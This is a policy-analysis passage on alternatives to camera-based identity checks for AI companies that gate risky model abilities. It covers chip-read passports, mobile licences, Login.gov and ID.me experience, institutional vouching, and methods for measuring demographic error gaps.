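Reading a passport's chip can replace the error-prone step of judging a photo of the document. Ana, the biologist, would hold her passport against her phone, which reads the chip using the same short-range radio as contactless payments. The chip holds her name, date of birth and portrait, along with the issuing country's digital signature. If anyone alters the data, the signature no longer matches. The software does not have to interpret glare or a worn hologram, and it compares her face with a clean digital portrait instead of a small printed one.

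Reading a passport's chip should help people with worn or unfamiliar documents most, though there are no published results by group to confirm it. The company still needs a face match because a stolen passport has a genuine chip, and the portrait it compares against may still be old. People without a passport don't benefit, although many residence permits carry a similar chip. If Anthropic accepts residence permits, it could help immigrants at almost no cost by saying so.

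A mobile driving licence works in a similar way. The state signs the data, and the phone passes on only the details the company needs. *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification* (Will, 2026) reports that Login.gov now accepts these licences from Google Wallet and Samsung Wallet. GSA wants the signature to protect the service from deepfakes and counterfeit cards. OpenAI and Anthropic could accept digital licences the same way, which would avoid the problem of photographing a phone screen.

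Twenty states and one territory offer mobile licences to about 71.5 million people, but only 8 million, or 11%, use one. People usually have to scan the plastic card and record their face to add a licence to a digital wallet, so the gap could also move to that earlier stage. Login.gov keeps mobile licences optional, which is sensible while so few people have them.

Checking details against the issuer's records could verify a genuine card that the software cannot read. The company sends the name, date of birth and document number, and the issuer confirms whether they match. A thief who has copied someone's card could pass, so this too needs a face match. It also works badly for people with few records. In *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, White House budget director Vought (2026) made Login.gov the default for federal agencies but let them keep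 other methods for groups such as young people and people living abroad, who may have limited official records. Recent immigrants applying to an AI company for access may have the same difficulty.

### Human reviewers

A trained reviewer can accept a marriage certificate or see that a licence is only scratched. Reviewers are less reliable at comparing faces, especially faces from groups they rarely see. The federation's survey of the research found that algorithms tend to fail on pairs of faces that people also find hard. In some cases, combining a weaker human judgment with the software's result was less accurate than using the software alone.

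A company could let its reviewers ask for a new photo, a second document or a video call. This costs more, and a skilled impostor may still persuade a reviewer.

### What happened at Login.gov

GSA avoided one possible source of unfairness at Login.gov by holding back face matching, but it had no adequate replacement ready. Many agencies wanted a level of NIST's standard that requires either a biometric comparison or an in-person check, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov adds selfie biometrics for May pilot*. The inspector general began an evaluation in April 2022, after GSA's lawyers reported possible misconduct. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards*, GSA knew that the service did not meet the standard and failed to tell the agencies that used it.

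In October 2023, GSA announced that users would eventually have three more ways to prove their identity: a face match, a visit to a post office, or an online route without automated face matching, such as a video call with a trained person. Some agencies already offered post office visits to people who had failed online verification. Nextgov's *GSA to pilot face matching technology this summer for Login* (2024) reported that GSA would let anyone choose a post office visit from the start, at 18,000 locations. More than 99% of Americans live within ten miles of a participating post office.

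The delay caused problems for the agencies that use Login.gov. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed them, 12 complained about the mismatch with NIST's standard, nine about technical problems and eight about uncertain costs. GSA (2024) announced in October that an independent assessor had certified both the face-matching route and the post-office route, and that all users could choose between them.

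GSA's caution about face matching was reasonable, given its own finding that such products rejected African Americans disproportionately, but it was wrong to hide from its customers that its check was weaker as a result. An AI company that dropped face matching over fairness would likewise have to say how much weaker its check had become, and it would need another route ready. GSA has not shown whether its post-office route narrowed any gap, because it has published no pass rates by group for either route.

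Checking ID at a post office avoids the phone camera and the liveness check. It does not help someone without an accepted ID, and a ten-mile trip is hard for someone who has no car or cannot take time off work. The Department of Veterans Affairs is also trying in-person checks (Graham, 2026, *VA rolls out CLEAR login option and in-person identity verification pilot*). An AI company with users worldwide would need a partner in each country, and no AI company has announced such a plan.

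GSA's contracts give a rough idea of what online checks cost. Biometric Update reported that GSA hired eight identity-checking providers for ten years for a total of $194.5 million. That is about 40 cents a year for each of the 49 million people who used Login.gov in 2023, but the cost per identity check must be higher because many of those people only signed in. Kimery (2026), in *Xcelerate and Socure take $163M Login.gov identity proofing work into mobile IDs*, reports that two contractors have extended their $163 million of Login.gov work to mobile licences.

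### ID.me's video queue

When millions of Americans applied for unemployment benefits during the pandemic, ID.me, a private identity-checking company, was already sending people its software could not verify to a video call with a member of staff. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), 10% to 15% of users needed a call. Some of them were impostors, and the company says agencies often sent it people they already suspected, so this is not a false rejection rate.

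ID.me's own records, which the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published, give the average wait in minutes after a user had uploaded all the documents:

| State | April 2021 | July 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 575 | 3 | 89 |
| California | 281 | 3 | 120 |
| New Jersey | 6 | 3 | 95 |
| Mississippi | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In April 2021 the average wait was at least four hours in 14 of the 21 states. ID.me had also removed the option to book an appointment because it considered appointments inefficient. Long queues are hardest on people who borrow a device or use a library computer, so a fallback open to everyone can still create a gap. The three-minute waits in July show that a video fallback can work when there are enough staff for the number of callers.

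The congressional investigators said New Jersey had the shortest waits of any state and credited its in-person option. But Mississippi's average wait in the same month was one minute, and New Jersey's average rose to 95 minutes the following January. In-person checks may have shortened waits, but these records are weak evidence for that.

An AI company could estimate how many staff it would need. If it checked 100,000 people a month and 12% needed a ten-minute call, the calls would take 2,000 hours a month, or full-time work for about 13 people. It would need more staff at busy times, such as when it launches a new model. Anthropic says it checks only a small number of users, so it could probably afford this.

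### Vouching by an employer or institution

Someone whose card is rejected may know an institution that can confirm who they are. NIST's guidelines allow an "applicant reference", a person who vouches for the applicant, and OpenAI's enterprise route already lets an approved employer choose which staff get access. A company could extend this to universities, professional bodies or established open-source security projects.

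Employers usually check a person's documents before hiring them, so access through an employer can avoid camera checks entirely. However, an attacker might commit fraud by setting up a fake firm or bribing an administrator. The AI company can reduce this risk by vetting the institution and withdrawing access from all its members after abuse, though withdrawing access would also punish honest members. People without an employer gain nothing unless an institution accepts outsiders. An independent security researcher could instead present a record of responsibly reported flaws, but this would be better evidence of competence than of legal identity.

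### Rules for AI access

An AI company can reduce wrongful rejections without improving its identity check by requiring fewer people to take it. It could require the check only for the riskiest ability, such as writing working attacks on software, and leave the rest of the model open. OpenAI's Daybreak resembles this design because a rejected researcher can still use the standard model. The drawback is that some people will misuse the open part of the model. The error gap between demographic groups also remains for people who need the restricted ability.

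Companies can also avoid checking the same person twice. If each check rejects 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and the results are independent, two compulsory checks reject 19% of group A and 36% of group B, widening the gap from 10 points to 17. Vought criticised federal agencies for needlessly repeating identity checks at considerable cost. OpenAI's rule that some former Daybreak users must verify again has the same drawback.

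A hardware security key, a small device that a person plugs into a computer or taps on a phone to sign in, can replace repeat face checks. If Ana registers one when she passes her first check, later sign-ins can be matched to that key without another selfie. The key cannot show who she is, so she still needs the initial check unless an employer has vouched for her. She could also lend the key to someone. Daybreak Blue requires both a key and an identity check, so at present the key is an extra hurdle for applicants.

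A rejected applicant also needs to know what to change. The company can name the step that failed without revealing the signals it uses to detect fraud. An appeal should go to someone with the power to change the result. Nobody has published a test of how much explanations or appeals narrow an error gap at an AI company.

### Measuring the gap without a race database

A company can publish pass rates by group without storing every user's race. It can recruit volunteers and put them through its real check at its real settings, as GSA did in the trial that *Equity in Action* (2024) describes. The volunteers' demographic answers would stay separate from customer accounts.

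The cost of testing depends on how small a gap the company wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% rejection rate from a 15% rate, it would need about 700 people in each group. Distinguishing 10% from 12% would take about 3,800 per group. At the $25 that GSA paid each participant, two groups would cost about $35,000 for the larger gap and $190,000 for the smaller one, not including recruitment and staff.

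Volunteers may differ from real applicants, so a company could also survey a sample of applicants using randomised response, an old technique for asking about sensitive subjects. To estimate how often it rejects people from group B, it would ask each applicant in the sample to toss a coin privately before seeing the result of their identity check. If the coin lands heads, they say truthfully whether they belong to the group. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails.

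If a share π of applicants belongs to the group, the share who answer yes is π/2 + 1/4. The company can work backwards from the total without knowing which answers are true:

- Of 100,000 applicants, 30% answer yes, so group B makes up 10% of them, or 10,000 people.
- Of the 12,000 whom the check rejects, 35% answer yes, so group B makes up 20% of them, or 2,400 people.
- The check therefore rejects 24% of group B and 10.7% of everyone else.

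In this example, someone who answers yes still has a 75% chance of not belonging to the group, so a leak would reveal little about any one person. But the coin adds noise, so for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, the company needs about nine times as many answers as with a direct question. People who distrust the company may also skip the question or ignore the coin.

Software could instead guess each applicant's skin tone from the selfie, but bad lighting would distort the guess in the cases that matter, and the data would leave out people who never managed to take a selfie.

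Synthetic faces avoid the use of personal data. Baltsou, Sarridis and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks*, generated 27,780 images of 926 invented people, including features such as burn scars. Two widely used face models performed unequally across races and genders on these images, and did worse when the images looked like ID photos. Such a set can screen a face-matching algorithm cheaply, but it doesn't test the algorithm with real phones or licences. The image generators also struggled with less common features such as albinism and vitiligo, so the set may miss some of the people most at risk.

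These methods don't show a company which rejected applicants in its live system were genuine. It could check by offering a random sample of them a video call. Suppose it invites 200, and 120 prove their identity, 10 turn out to be impostors and 70 never reply. Between 60% and 95% of the rejections in the sample were wrong, depending on how many of the 70 were genuine. The company could repeat this for each group, using the volunteers' or coin-toss answers to identify gaps worth investigating. No identity-check provider or AI company appears to have published results from such a sample.
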